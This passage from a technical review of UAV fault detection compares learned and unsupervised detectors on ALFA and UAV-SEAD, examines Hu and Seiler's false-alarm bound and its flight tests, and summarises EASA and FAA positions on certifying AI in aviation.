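When Wang and colleagues removed any one of three main components from their detector, its F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.55. A plain random forest, which also uses decision trees, scored 0.822 on the same task. It is odd that a detector with most of its parts intact should do so much worse, so the result needs independent replication.

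Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *AeroTSBoost*. They describe each channel in a window with 18 statistics, such as its average, range and change from start to end, and pass these to LightGBM. They tested the method on ALFA and on UAV-SEAD, which contains recordings from drones in operation. The faults in UAV-SEAD were not staged, and they affect the drone's estimate of its position and motion. The table gives the AUPRC on flights kept out of training.

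| Detector | Learned from labelled faults? | ALFA | UAV-SEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeroTSBoost | Yes | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Isolation forest | No | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction from a few main patterns | No | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Guessing | – | About 0.18 | About 0.07 |

The detectors trained on labelled faults did far better than the two that weren't, which were hardly better than guessing on ALFA. A new aircraft has no recordings of its own failures, so it can't supply labelled faults for training. Testing on flights held out of training also doesn't show how a detector handles new kinds of fault. The labels in ALFA include 23 engine failures but only two elevator failures, so a detector can score well mainly by recognising engine failures.

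AeroTSBoost scored lower on UAV-SEAD partly because a smaller share of the windows are faulty, which makes high precision harder to reach. The score also varied by fault type, from 0.66 for errors in externally supplied position data to 0.10 for altitude errors. It was 0.41 for mechanical and electrical faults, but the test sets contained only about six such events on average.

Small differences in scores between papers mean little. On the same flights, the random forest has an AUPRC of 0.956 in one of these papers and 0.884 in the other. This difference, which must come from how the data were prepared and split, is far larger than TGTV's lead over LightGBM. A large number of windows can also make results look more precise than they are. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses 3,043 windows from a six-rotor drone with healthy or chipped propeller blades, but they come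 from only 18 flights, and the paper cautions against over-interpreting individual estimates.

None of these scores can be compared with the 88 percent from 2019, which counts flights rather than windows. Wei, Li and colleagues also used the test labels to choose the thresholds for their F1 scores, and they filled gaps in the data using later readings. They say a detector running in flight would need a different method, because it wouldn't have those later readings yet.

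### Checking a theory with six flights

In *Certification Analysis for a Model-Based UAV Fault Detection System*, Hu and Seiler used flight data to test a theory of how often a detector raises false alarms. If the theory holds for false alarm rates that can be measured, engineers have more reason to trust it for rates too low to measure.

The aircraft had a wingspan of 1.27 metres, a mass of 1.9 kilograms and a conventional autopilot. The detector predicted the roll rate from the commanded bank angle and raised an alarm when the measured roll rate differed from the prediction by more than a threshold.

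The theory has to allow for correlation between successive residuals. If *Q*₁ is the chance that one sample raises no alarm and *Q*₂ the chance that two in a row raise none, the chance of a false alarm within *N* samples is at most

1 − *Q*₂·(*Q*₂/*Q*₁)^(*N* − 2)

With invented values of 0.99 for *Q*₁ and 0.988 for *Q*₂, the limit for five samples is 1.8 percent. Treating the samples as independent would give 4.9 percent, because it ignores that false alarms tend to cluster.

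Hu and Seiler made six fault-free flights of 20 seconds each. They fitted a model of the noise to one flight and divided the other five into groups of five samples. To reduce correlation between groups, they used only every second one, which left 500.

For the roll rate, the theory held for thresholds up to about 29 degrees per second. Above that, false alarms were more frequent than the limit allows. This matters because a detector needs high thresholds to keep its false alarm rate low. The noise had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occurred more often than in a normal distribution. Hu and Seiler suspect that abrupt changes in bank angle made the noise stronger at some moments than at others.

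In a note later added to the paper, Hu writes that the proof behind the formula has a flaw. The limit holds only for noise with an additional property, and he hasn't shown that this aircraft's noise has it. Other formulas could replace this one. The heavy tails are visible in the noise itself, so they don't depend on the proof.

The flights also provide too little data to confirm a false alarm rate below 1 in 500, the rate given by a single false alarm in 500 groups. Each group lasts a tenth of a second, so that is about 72 false alarms an hour, or 7,200 times the rate that Samy and Postlethwaite give for existing aircraft systems.

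### Faults in the air and faults in recordings

Hu and Seiler also flew the real aircraft three times with simulated faults. An error in the aileron deflection began to grow seven seconds into the flight and reached 5 degrees at 20 seconds. At 12 seconds, the roll-rate reading jumped by 80 degrees per second.

The aileron error had minimal impact on the flight because the autopilot compensated for it. When this happens, a detector that compares the commanded bank angle with the roll rate has little to detect. The jump in the roll-rate reading showed up in the residual immediately, but it was tens of thousands of times the PH-LAB's normal gyroscope bias.

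Adding faults to a recording of a real flight is safer and cheaper than causing them in the air. The tester keeps the real noise, vibration and timing, knows exactly when the fault begins, and can try hundreds of severities on one flight. But the autopilot can't react to a fault that is added after the flight.

Hu and Seiler's published aircraft model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When the roll-rate reading jumps by 80 degrees per second, the autopilot counters a roll that isn't happening, which rolls the aircraft the other way at about 30 degrees per second for a fraction of a second, until the outer loop corrects the bank angle. The error in the residual therefore dips to about 50 degrees per second, whereas an edited recording would show 80 throughout. Either value would trigger an alarm, but for a small bias close to the threshold, a 40 percent dip could delay or prevent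 the alarm.

Real recordings are most useful for measuring false alarms, since post-hoc injection into them has the same limits as with simulated flights.

Flight recordings occasionally contain a real sensor failure. In the flight-test data used by de Silva and colleagues, one of two redundant sensors broke after about 40 minutes and began giving erratic readings. The detector's estimate often disagreed with both sensors, even while both worked, but its averaged error rose clearly only after the failure. A detector can therefore work with an inaccurate model if the model's error is small compared with the fault. This evidence comes from a real aircraft, but it covers only a single, conspicuous failure.

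### Why testers need both

The most dangerous faults are the hardest to test safely in flight. Keipour and colleagues had a safety pilot and fixed the elevator at zero rather than at the end of its travel. Hu and Seiler point out that it would be too risky to fly often with faults that could destabilise the aircraft. Rare events also take many flights to measure. They estimate that checking a false alarm probability of 1 percent per hour would take at least 1,000 one-hour flights, or at least 3,000 flights with their aircraft, which can stay up for about 20 minutes.

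One proposal uses theoretical analysis for many steady flight conditions, simulation for manoeuvres, and flight tests at a few typical conditions to check the assumptions behind both. The flight tests are essential because the analysis and the simulation can share the same mistake. If both assume Gaussian noise, for example, they will agree and still underestimate the false alarm rate.

Learned autopilots need this check too. A flight test can expose problems in the learning, such as the inverted parameters in two of the Citation trials described in the first section. But meeting a tracking specification in flight is only weak evidence of how a controller would handle a jammed elevator or a frozen gyroscope.

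### What regulators ask for

On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). On its page for the proposal, EASA describes it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, the methods behind most of the detectors described here. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

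In a 2026 discussion paper on its approach to AI, EASA calls for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring, a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and controls on whether the data are representative. For fault testing, this suggests that a manufacturer should state the flight conditions in which the system must work and justify why the simulated faults are representative of what could happen in those conditions. These principles are general and do not specify how many simulated flights would be enough.

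In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation and describes systems that learn as a new challenge. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning adds that traditional design assurance isn't enough for such systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that the agency planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a path to certification early in development.

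Methods for verifying learned systems in aircraft are still under study. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current methods, including for autonomous flight control, and describes continuing uncertainty about how to use and certify these systems with confidence.
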